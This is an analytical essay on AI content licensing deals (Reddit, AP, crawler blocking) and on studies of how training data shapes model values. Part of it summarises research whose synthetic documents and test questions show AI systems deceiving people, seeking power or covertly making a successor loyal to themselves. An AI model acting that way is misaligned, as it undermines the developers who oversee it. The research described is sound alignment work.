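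mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, which summarises the company's filings and announcements, describes what buyers get. They receive new posts continuously through the Data API, an interface that lets software request posts in a structured form, as well as a bulk transfer every quarter. Google said that it could both train on the posts and display them. It also said that the deal did not change how it used pages its crawler could already reach. So if the licence ended, Google would lose the feed, but Googlebot could still read the public site.

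OpenAI signed a licensing deal with Reddit in May 2024, which press estimates valued at about $70 million a year. OpenAI also became a Reddit advertising partner, and Reddit began building features on OpenAI's models. That summer Reddit blocked most automated crawlers so that other AI companies would need a licence too. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in August 2025 Reddit blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from most of its pages because AI companies could copy old posts from there.

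From August 2024 to June 2025, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site, according to the analytics company Profound. This gave Reddit grounds to ask for more money. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about a fee that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. Reddit also wanted Google to encourage searchers to join its forums, where they would write posts that Google could later train on.

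A fee tied to citations could rise and fall quickly. The marketing company Semrush found Reddit cited in close to 60% of ChatGPT's responses in early August 2025 and in around 10% by mid-September. If OpenAI had paid Reddit per citation, Reddit would have lost about five sixths of its income from ChatGPT in six weeks. The analyst Kevin Indig attributed the drop to a change in Google's results pages. If he is right, ChatGPT had been finding many of the Reddit threads it cited through Google, even though OpenAI was paying Reddit for a feed.

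### The talks in 2026

Reddit reports licensing as part of "other revenue", which also includes products it sells directly to users. This revenue rose from $114.7 million in 2024 to $140.0 million in 2025, and was $130.0 million in the first three quarters of 2026, according to figures mythos.one takes from Reddit's filings. The growth shows that the business is healthy, but it doesn't show that restricting access to the site raised the price of licenses, because Reddit has announced no renewal of its main contracts.

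Those contracts seem close to expiring. On 30 September 2026, Reddit had yet to earn $62.4 million from signed contracts, most of it from long-term content licences, and expected to earn $30.5 million of that in 2027. The other $31.9 million must come in the last quarter of 2026 or after 2027. The reported prices of the Google and OpenAI deals total $32.5 million a quarter, so the signed contracts probably cover the rest of 2026 and about one quarter of 2027.

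On 22 July 2026 Reddit's shares fell after press reports about the Google deal. *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) said the reports meant that Reddit "won't extend" it. Eight days later Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, was less definite, telling an analyst on an earnings call that the range of outcomes was wide and that the deals "aren't binary" (Reddit, 2026). He listed four uses for the posts, which were training, post-training "to teach models how to talk", grounding, and serving as a search index. Reddit could sell some of these and refuse others. He also said that there were buyers besides Google and OpenAI.

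He announced no new deal, and on 31 July the shares fell 21%, their worst day since the company went public. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, attributes the fall to investors who had hoped for licensing income. The size of the fall suggests a further cause, since Reddit, with about 207 million shares, lost some $7.7 billion in market value, or about 55 times its other revenue for 2025. An analyst on the call told Huffman that the share price was weak because the number of daily users in the US had slipped. Investors may have feared for the advertising business at least as much as for the licences.

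Reddit continued to restrict free access to its data. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that the company planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts, in November 2026, and to end access to its older public data interface in March 2027. Paying customers keep their access. If the estimate above is right, the free interface will close at about the time the main contracts expire, and a developer that lets its licence lapse will have fewer ways to get the posts for free.

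On 29 October Huffman announced that people would have to sign in to see most of Reddit, partly to deter software from copying its pages (scraping). *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (Gach, 2026) reports that Reddit will test this outside the US before extending it to everyone from 2027. But people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page it leads to, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026), so a scraper with a list of search results could presumably see those pages too.

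Reddit will continue to license its content. As of early December 2026, neither Reddit nor Google appears to have announced a renewal of their licensing deal, and Reddit still described renewal as an open choice in its third-quarter filing.

### What search traffic is worth to Reddit

Reddit's posts help Google answer questions on the results page, and people who get an answer there have less reason to visit Reddit. Huffman said in July that AI Overviews had not yet helped websites as much as the old list of links had. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports that in October, visits from search engines fell by an average of more than a million each week. Huffman blamed Google's AI features and warned that if the decline continued, daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage from about 130 million. In July, though, he had also mentioned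 a decline in traffic to Reddit's machine-translated pages abroad, so AI answers may not explain the whole loss.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit* reports that in late 2025 Huffman put Google's share of Reddit's traffic at about half. Google's share of the income is much smaller, because app users and signed-in users account for over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Signed-in users are also about five times as active as the rest.

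Even so, the remaining visitors are worth more than the licences. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. If visitors who had not signed in brought in just under a fifth of that, they were worth up to $170 million, about three and a half times the $48 million of other revenue. Some also become regular users, and Reddit's growth plans depend on persuading more to do so. If Reddit blocked Googlebot to force up the price of a licence, it could lose far more in advertising than it could gain in fees. In the earlier bargaining example, a publisher that stood to lose enough search traffic had to accept a price of zero for the same reason.

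Huffman told investors that training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews were "all independent decisions". For most of the time since AI Overviews began, Google did not let websites make these decisions separately. The controls that Britain ordered in June 2026, and that Google said it would offer worldwide, could let Reddit refuse AI uses while staying in the search results, although Google might then answer the same questions using other forums.

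Gach finds it ironic that Reddit sold its posts to the companies that now threaten it. But refusing Google a licence in 2024 would not have kept the posts out of AI Overviews, because Google's use of public pages did not depend on the licence. Reddit would have gone without the fee and probably lost much of the same traffic.

### Reddit in court

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's software had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped. The suit is based on contract and unfair competition law rather than copyright, because users own the copyright in their posts. Anthropic disputes the claims and tried to move the case from a California state court to a federal one, arguing that they are really copyright claims.

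In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later ruled in *Bartz*, dismissed X's original complaint against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites for its customers. He reasoned that a platform could not use state law to create a private version of copyright over posts that belong to its users. If other courts agree, a platform that wants to keep scrapers out will have to rely mostly on technical barriers.

Reddit's October 2025 suit against Perplexity concerns posts allegedly collected from Google's results pages rather than from Reddit itself. The suit also names three companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, that Reddit accuses of collecting them. As evidence, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and says that Perplexity's service produced its contents within hours. Perplexity replied that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions and does not train models on them.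 The claims rest partly on the US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The locks here were Google's, so Reddit has to persuade the court that it can sue over them.

Neither suit appears to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026, so Reddit has made scraping legally riskier but has not established that it is unlawful. The Perplexity case also shows how hard it is to withhold posts from AI companies while letting Google show them to everyone.

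### Anthropic and the Associated Press

The Associated Press was in a better position to bargain. Most of its revenue comes from licensing, so it has little search traffic to lose by turning a developer away. It also had election-night polling data, which Anthropic could not have copied earlier.

Adweek first reported Anthropic's licence with the AP, citing two people familiar with it, and called it the first time Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for content. As Ehsan points out, the reported deal covered polling data for election night. Adweek did not report that it included election results, the AP's calls of winners, or its archive, and no report suggests that Anthropic is allowed to train on any AP material. The price and length of the deal are not public.

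Anthropic's need for live figures on election night is enough to explain why it paid. It was not settling a claim by a news publisher, since none had sued it. Publishers had kept blocking its crawlers, which may also have led to the deal, but Ehsan doesn't say that it did, and Anthropic did not comment.

If blocking did matter, it was probably because it removed substitutes for the AP's data. A developer whose crawler can read fifty news sites can piece together the AP's figures from their live coverage, a few minutes late. If most of those sites block the crawler, the developer has to find a supplier. The other publishers would then have raised the value of the AP's licence without earning anything themselves.

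### How many sites block crawlers, and which crawlers obey

Blocking spread quickly among news publishers. Richard Fletcher's *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?* (Reuters Institute, 2024) covers the most widely used news sites in ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of them had asked OpenAI's crawlers not to access their pages, and 24% had asked the same of Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 20% in Mexico and Poland to 79% in the US. A developer that respected those requests would have lost much more American news than Polish news.

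*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training collection taken from Common Crawl. Robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens, but 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of those restrictions had appeared within a year. So the sites that closed first were those with the most new material to sell. C4 dates from 2019, however, so anyone who had downloaded it still had the text.

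These studies counted requests, which crawlers can ignore. TollBit, which charges AI crawlers on behalf of publishers, found that about 13% of AI bots' visits in the second quarter of 2025 disregarded robots.txt, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but independent research also found that some bots ignore robots.txt. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions on their university's websites and tracked the responses of 130 identifiable bots over 40 days. The bots obeyed mild instructions, such as a request to slow down, more often than strict ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

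In August 2025, Cloudflare tested whether ChatGPT and Perplexity obeyed websites' instructions to keep crawlers out. It set up new websites that no search engine had listed, barred all crawlers, and asked the chatbots about the contents. ChatGPT's crawler read the instructions and stopped. Perplexity's service gave detailed answers, and Cloudflare reported that when it blocked the company's declared crawler, another visited disguised as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it too benefits from such findings.

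A robots.txt file mainly affects companies that already obey it. These companies often have a reputation to protect and the money to pay for a licence.

Blocking can also hurt the site that does it. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers with similar ones that did not. Blocking reduced total traffic by 23% and visits by real people by 14%. Publishers chose whether to block, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the comparison missed. If the estimate is roughly right, a large newspaper that blocks crawlers needs licence fees big enough to make up for losing about one in seven visits by real people.

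### New posts and old copies

Reddit had 26 billion posts and comments in July 2026 and 27 billion in October. If people keep adding a billion a quarter, a developer that lost all access in October would be missing about 4 billion out of 31 billion a year later, or 13%. That gap would hardly matter for training a general model on how people argue, complain or explain things, but the developer would have none of the relevant threads for answering a question about a phone released the month before.

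Many people already have copies of older Reddit posts. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), by Baumgartner and colleagues, gave researchers access to 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to early 2019, nearly a quarter of everything on Reddit today. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to new posts in 2023 but could not recall the existing copies. Google and OpenAI have had later material through their licences, and their existing models have already learned from it, whatever the contracts require the companies to delete.

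Huffman told investors that much of the writing on Reddit, such as parenting advice and film reviews, is "timeless". He meant that Reddit should show its users more of it. But old copies of timeless posts also stay useful to developers, which weakens Reddit's position when it sells training rights to a company that has those copies. A developer starting today, with no copy and no licence, has a stronger reason to pay. Withholding old text therefore hurts newcomers more than it hurts Google or OpenAI, as people who worry about entrenchment expect.

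Reddit's best chance of a higher price is in selling threads for grounding, because an assistant needs new ones every day and an old copy can't supply them. Few other sites have as many first-hand accounts of products, illnesses and jobs, although some of Reddit's are now disguised advertisements. To use that advantage, Reddit has to stop scrapers from taking new threads out of Google's results and be able to refuse Google's AI features without losing its search listing. A renewal with Google in early 2027 at well above $60 million a year would be the first good evidence that a platform can gain this way. If the contract lapses and Google's answers don't get worse, Reddit will have overestimated how much Google needs its posts.

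## How far training data sets a model's values

Charging more for new threads would not by itself give Reddit influence over a model's values. Its influence would depend on whether models take their values from the text they train on, which researchers can test by training otherwise identical models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

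### Text about AI and the conduct of AI models

The researchers trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The first got this text unfiltered. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The third got the unfiltered text plus millions of machine-written stories, papers and news articles in which AI systems deceive people or grab power. The fourth got similar documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well. The extra documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

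The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned, which here means it would help an AI survive, gain resources or keep its own goals against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The score was the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action, so random guessing would score 50%.

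| Text about AI | Before post-training, questions with matching documents | Before post-training, other questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | Above 9% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | Between 9% and 34% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each question in the first column, so a model could have done well on those questions by learning the right answer to each scenario. They generated none for the questions in the second column, but the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did just as well on them, so it had learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios.

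All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows their scores when the prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Post-training improved the unfiltered model's score, but it was still 25 points below that of the model trained on well-behaved AI.

The documents about misbehaving AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train out later. If so, a supplier can't assume that its text will make the finished model more likely to behave as the text describes.

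Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 6-point difference between the unfiltered model and the one trained on text about misbehaving AI could be chance. The 36-point improvement is probably too large to be chance. The post-training was also poorly suited to countering the effects of pretraining, because its safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking.

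No publisher owns thousands of documents written to teach an AI how to behave in one situation. The filtered model is better evidence of what ordinary writing does, because the researchers only removed existing web pages. This filtering lowered the score from 45% to 31%, but they had to remove 9% of the documents, far more than any one licensor supplies.

### Reward models start with leanings of their own

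Post-training can also carry forward pretraining's influence through the reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If the reward model gives two answers scores of a and b, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a 2-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable.

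*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for how training on scores changes a model's answers. Ideally, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the scores count.

The model in the earlier newspaper example uses "pension reform" 70% of the time and "pension cuts" otherwise. If the reward model gives both phrases the same score, the split stays at 70 to 30. With β at 1, scoring "cuts" 0.85 higher would make the split even, while scoring "reform" 0.5 higher would raise its share to 79%. A reward model might score one phrase higher even if nobody trained it on pensions, because it started out as a pretrained language model.

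To find out whether reward models keep such leanings, Christian and colleagues examined ten leading ones, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and compared how each model scored every possible one-token answer. The Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion. The difference is one of emphasis, because communion words outnumbered agency words even in the Llama-based models' top ten answers. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference.

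Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Tests with other amounts of data suggested that roughly 100,000 pairs would bring the two close together, but even that amount did not close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

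So a developer can collect many human judgements and still end up with a scorer that partly reflects the model it started from. This finding doesn't show which text was responsible, because Llama and Gemma come from different companies that made many different choices besides their training data. One-word answers also show only a small part of a model's values. The finding matters most to companies that build on someone else's model.

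### What survives ordinary training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, values learned from text largely survived post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They generated about 2,500 documents, written like institutional reports, that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. They trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions with pro-animal answers. They then trained both copies further on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. At each stage, another AI model graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects.

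| Ordinary examples afterwards | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the gains survive later fine-tuning. The large lead at the start is also hard to interpret, because the documents gave the first copy about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

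Both copies had learned from pro-animal text, though, so the table shows only that the documents lost their advantage over the questions and answers, not that the text no longer had any effect. Measuring that would have required a third copy trained on neither. A separate experiment did include such a control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal welfare documents showed more compassion towards people than the control did, even after ordinary fine-tuning. The animal welfare documents had not mentioned people. A supplier's text could therefore have lasting effects on subjects it never covers, though this test had only 15 questions.

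Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added their documents to a model that had already been post-trained. But in another experiment they started from a model without post-training, and ordinary fine-tuning still removed much of the compassion. The amount of text may be a better explanation, since Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

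Timing may also matter. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents about well-behaved AI only near the end of training. In one comparison, models gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after post-training when the documents appeared only in a short final stage, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that timing made a much bigger difference. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, in which an imagined assistant reacts to the preceding text according to a written set of principles. The comments added only 0.55% to the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters got them from the beginning of pretraining, and another got the same comments only at the end. Both models had the same post-training.

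The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the comments weren't written to address. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model that had the comments from the beginning put truthfulness and justice first. The model that got them late and the models that never got them put learning and creativity first. The model that had the comments from the beginning also chose the risky option less often, by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training and 19 compared with the model that got them late.

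The disagreement may arise because the documents Tice and colleagues used showed AI systems making much the same kinds of choices as those in the test. Text added late in training may be enough to teach those choices, while changing how a model judges unfamiliar cases may require text from the start. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, which had little effect on the models' values. But the answers in all these mixtures expressed the same assistant's principles. When the researchers used ordinary answers instead, the early comments lost most of their advantage on the dilemmas. So pretraining could supply the values, but whether they appeared in the finished assistant depended on examples the developer chose later. The project put into practice "model raising", an idea that Aydin and colleagues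 had proposed. Aydin and two co-authors of that proposal also worked on the project, so an independent repeat would be especially useful.

### Governments as suppliers

All of these documents were artificial. State-controlled media are a more realistic case, because governments publish large amounts of text with a consistent point of view and usually let anyone copy it. Developers get this text without a licence, but it should affect the model the same way as if they had paid for it.

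Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced this influence in six linked studies, most of them about China. They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Real suppliers can therefore be much more important on their own subject than in the corpus as a whole, though the imaginary newspaper that dominated one country's political coverage was an extreme case.

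Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where people had presumably copied or quoted the material. A developer that excluded the known government and news sites would still train on most of this text.

Waight and colleagues then ran an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen little Chinese. They trained copies further on one of three sets of Chinese text:

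- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web pages without articles of either kind

Each copy then had standard post-training in English and answered 144 prompts about China in Chinese. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random pages answered that it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

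The researchers matched the two sets of news by topic and date, so the extra effect of the scripted articles probably came from how they covered events rather than which ones. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that one supplier's way of writing can change a model's political judgements. The result may overstate the effect on a leading model, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to balance the articles, and they came at the end of its pretraining. Its post-training was also not designed to correct its answers about China.

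Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and close to 50% of the time for other questions. The pattern also appeared in other models and with questions from real users. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

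These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from the effect of other text in the same language. Chinese writers might describe their country more warmly than foreigners do even when the state doesn't tell them what to write. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, which would change a model's answers even if the developer excluded all state media from the training data.

The studies used models from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated them on current models and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, answers tended to be more pro-government where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The companies' post-training has evidently not removed this difference,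 although it isn't clear that anyone there tried. Waight and colleagues think that extensive fine-tuning could remove it, as could translating questions into another language without the user seeing.

State media may have the most influence in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. When independent newspapers block crawlers and governments don't, official text makes up a larger share of the text that crawlers can collect. A newspaper that licenses its archive might therefore improve a model's understanding of a country, even if it never asks for influence over the model.

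### Political leanings and social media posts

Researchers can also look for a link by comparing the politics of a corpus with the politics of the model trained on it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They used other language models to classify a sample of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining and midtraining data contained 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two post-training datasets they examined, the ratios were 6.28 and 4.46, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

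They also compared each corpus with its model on eight issues, such as welfare, immigration and environmental protection. The average correlation was 0.88, so a model usually supported the policies favored in its training documents. In OLMo 3, the only one of the three for which they had data from every stage, the base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained versions.

This result can't show that a particular corpus shaped a particular model. The four collections of text used before post-training had nearly the same political leanings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so any of the models would probably have matched any of the collections almost as well as its own. The result does suggest that one newspaper's text would do little to change the overall leaning of a large corpus, since even collections with little text in common had such similar leanings.

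Social media posts are closer to what platforms sell. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) used posts on X from 2021 to 2023 to build a "junk" set of short, very popular posts and a control set of long posts that nobody had liked, shared or answered. They further trained four existing models on about 1.2 million tokens from either set or a mixture of the two, then gave each a short round of instruction training.

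The most dramatic change was on a multiple-choice personality test, where Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 out of 100 to 75.7 after training on junk posts. A high score means only that the model more often picked the answers that the test counts as psychopathic. Training on the control posts also raised the score, to 39.7, so about half of the increase was not due to the posts being junk. A half-and-half mixture of the two gave 29.4, lower than the control posts alone, which suggests that the measure is erratic.

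The loss of ability was more regular. On a set of hard school science questions, the same model's score fell from 77.2% to 57.2% after training on junk posts and to 72.1% after training on the control posts, and mixtures of the two gave scores in between. More instruction training repaired only part of the damage. A developer would notice such a drop and probably discard the model or change the data, which limits how much junk posts could affect anything else.

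### What post-training can override

People who think that developers set a model's values can point to *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which held pretraining fixed and varied the training that followed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) or Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). As training went on, the models answered 550 questions on 11 subjects, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

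The same pretrained model could end up with quite different views depending on the data used to fine-tune it. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

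Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. With a standard dataset, this usually moved the models' positions much less than fine-tuning had, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They found that the better and worse answers in such datasets tend to take the same position, so the pairs provide little signal for changing the model's. When they built pairs whose answers expressed clearly conflicting values, preference training could change the values the models had learned in fine-tuning.

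A developer can quickly change how its model talks about immigration by writing training examples on the subject. Developers also get examples from other sources, which can shape the model too. The neutral tone of the WildChat dataset, for instance, probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. A forum whose threads are used for fine-tuning may have more influence on a model's values than a newspaper whose much larger archive is used for pretraining.

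Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily a developer can undo a model's political leaning. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers to survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the US answer differently. They varied the mix from 0% to 100% Democratic answers so that the copies would lean to different degrees. They then trained each copy again on each of the eleven mixes.

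A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought every copy back to the middle. Preference training on a balanced mix left the copies close to where they had started, and bringing a strongly partisan copy back to the middle took a clear majority of answers from the other side. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, no mix could bring the most partisan copies back.

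These results favour developers, but a major limitation is that neither Liu and colleagues nor Bhatia and colleagues studied pretraining. Liu and colleagues had created the leanings by fine-tuning, so they showed only that a developer can reverse its own recent work. Leanings from trillions of tokens of pretraining could be harder to reverse.

Reversing a leaning may not remove it completely. Models whose first leaning had been reversed changed their answers more often when the researchers pressured them, for example through instructions in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the answers of partisan ones. The smaller models picked up the leaning even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. If that happens in commercial systems, a supplier's text could influence models whose developers never had it.

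*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is often relevant to claims that developers control models' values. The researchers gave 106 models scenarios based on established measures of human values and compared the answers with survey data from about 95,000 people. Advanced models clustered in a narrow range that did not match any country's population. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way companies train models to be safe and helpful. That is plausible, but pretraining could also explain the similarity. Companies pretrain on similar web pages, and Ceron and colleagues found that the politics of those pages can be alike.

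The experiments support the earlier guess, at least in models of this size, that developers have the most control over the subjects they deliberately train for. On other subjects, general post-training did not remove the benefit of training on documents about well-behaved AI, and commercial models still describe governments differently depending on the language.

### Removing one licensor's archive

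None of these studies measured how adding or removing one licensor's archive changes a leading model's values. Waight and colleagues came closest with their scripted articles, but they used a small model and say they can't show how a commercial system would have behaved without state media in its training text. Comparing a developer's models from before and after it signs a licence would not isolate the archive's effect, because too much else changes between releases.

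A proper test would train several models from scratch on nearly the same corpus. Suppose the archive belongs to the newspaper that usually writes "pension reform". There would be three versions of the corpus:

| Version | What takes the archive's place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, the archive stays in | Shows the model as the developer would build it |
| B | Other publishers' articles on the same subjects and dates | Compared with A, shows the effect of this newspaper's way of writing |
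| C | A random sample of other text | Compared with A, shows the whole effect of having the archive |

All versions would have the same number of tokens, with every other document in the same place. In B and C, the researchers would have to remove copies and long quotations of the newspaper's articles on other sites. Otherwise the models could still learn from the archive, as they could from most of the Chinese state's articles.

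Each version would need at least three training runs with different random starting points. If two runs of version A differ from each other as much as A differs from C, the archive has had no measurable effect. *Alignment Pretraining* could not make this check because its researchers had the resources for only one run of each version.

The researchers would test every model before and after two kinds of post-training, a general kind with no examples about pensions and one with a few thousand. If "reform" appears far more often in A's output than in C's before post-training and still does after the general kind, the archive has a lasting influence that the developer would have to look for. If a few thousand pension examples remove the difference, the developer can correct it once aware of it. If general post-training already removes the difference, people who worry about licensors' power over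 values have little to fear from this archive.

Besides word choice, the questions should cover whether the law is fair, how the model evaluates other welfare policies, and something far removed from welfare, such as whether the model will admit a mistake, to show how far any influence spreads. The researchers should fix the questions in advance, ask for open-ended as well as multiple-choice answers, and have people grade them without knowing which model wrote which answer. They should include factual questions too, since a model with no information about a law may sound neutral about it. They would also have to turn off web search, or the model might retrieve the newspaper's articles while answering.

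A small version is affordable. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so nine would cost about $360,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The computing needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 277 times as much. At the same price, each model would cost about $11 million, and nine would cost about $100 million.

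A developer could save most of that by keeping a copy of its model from just before midtraining and repeating only the later stages, with and without the archive. But this would miss any effect the archive has earlier in training, and Minder and colleagues found that early data can matter a great deal. The small version of the experiment could also mislead. In their smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, adding the comments from the beginning improved choices on the dilemmas by only about 2 points, compared with 18 in the larger one. Removing a newspaper might therefore affect a model the size of Claude or Gemini even if it made no difference to a small one.

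## Whether the deals give licensors influence over what models say

A publisher can affect a chatbot's answers without changing the model's parameters. Its contract might give it formal influence by restricting what the chatbot does with its articles. The chatbot might also use those articles more often than a competitor's, which gives the publisher practical influence. Researchers can measure this by asking the chatbot questions and counting the citations to each publisher.

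### What publishers' contracts control

Few outsiders have read a complete AI licensing contract. Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, say that licences for text routinely cover the right to summarise works, data retention and deletion, usage reports, attribution, and who pays if something a chatbot makes up causes legal trouble. Kelly's Media & the Machine survey of 44 deals describes similar terms.

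The clause on permitted uses determines which text a developer gets and whether the developer may train on it. News Corp, for example, excluded its news database Factiva and its book publisher HarperCollins from its agreement with OpenAI. An owner can withhold text from a model this way, but neither survey mentions a term about how much weight the developer must give the text it receives. A developer could repeat an archive four times or use a random quarter of it, as in the pension example.

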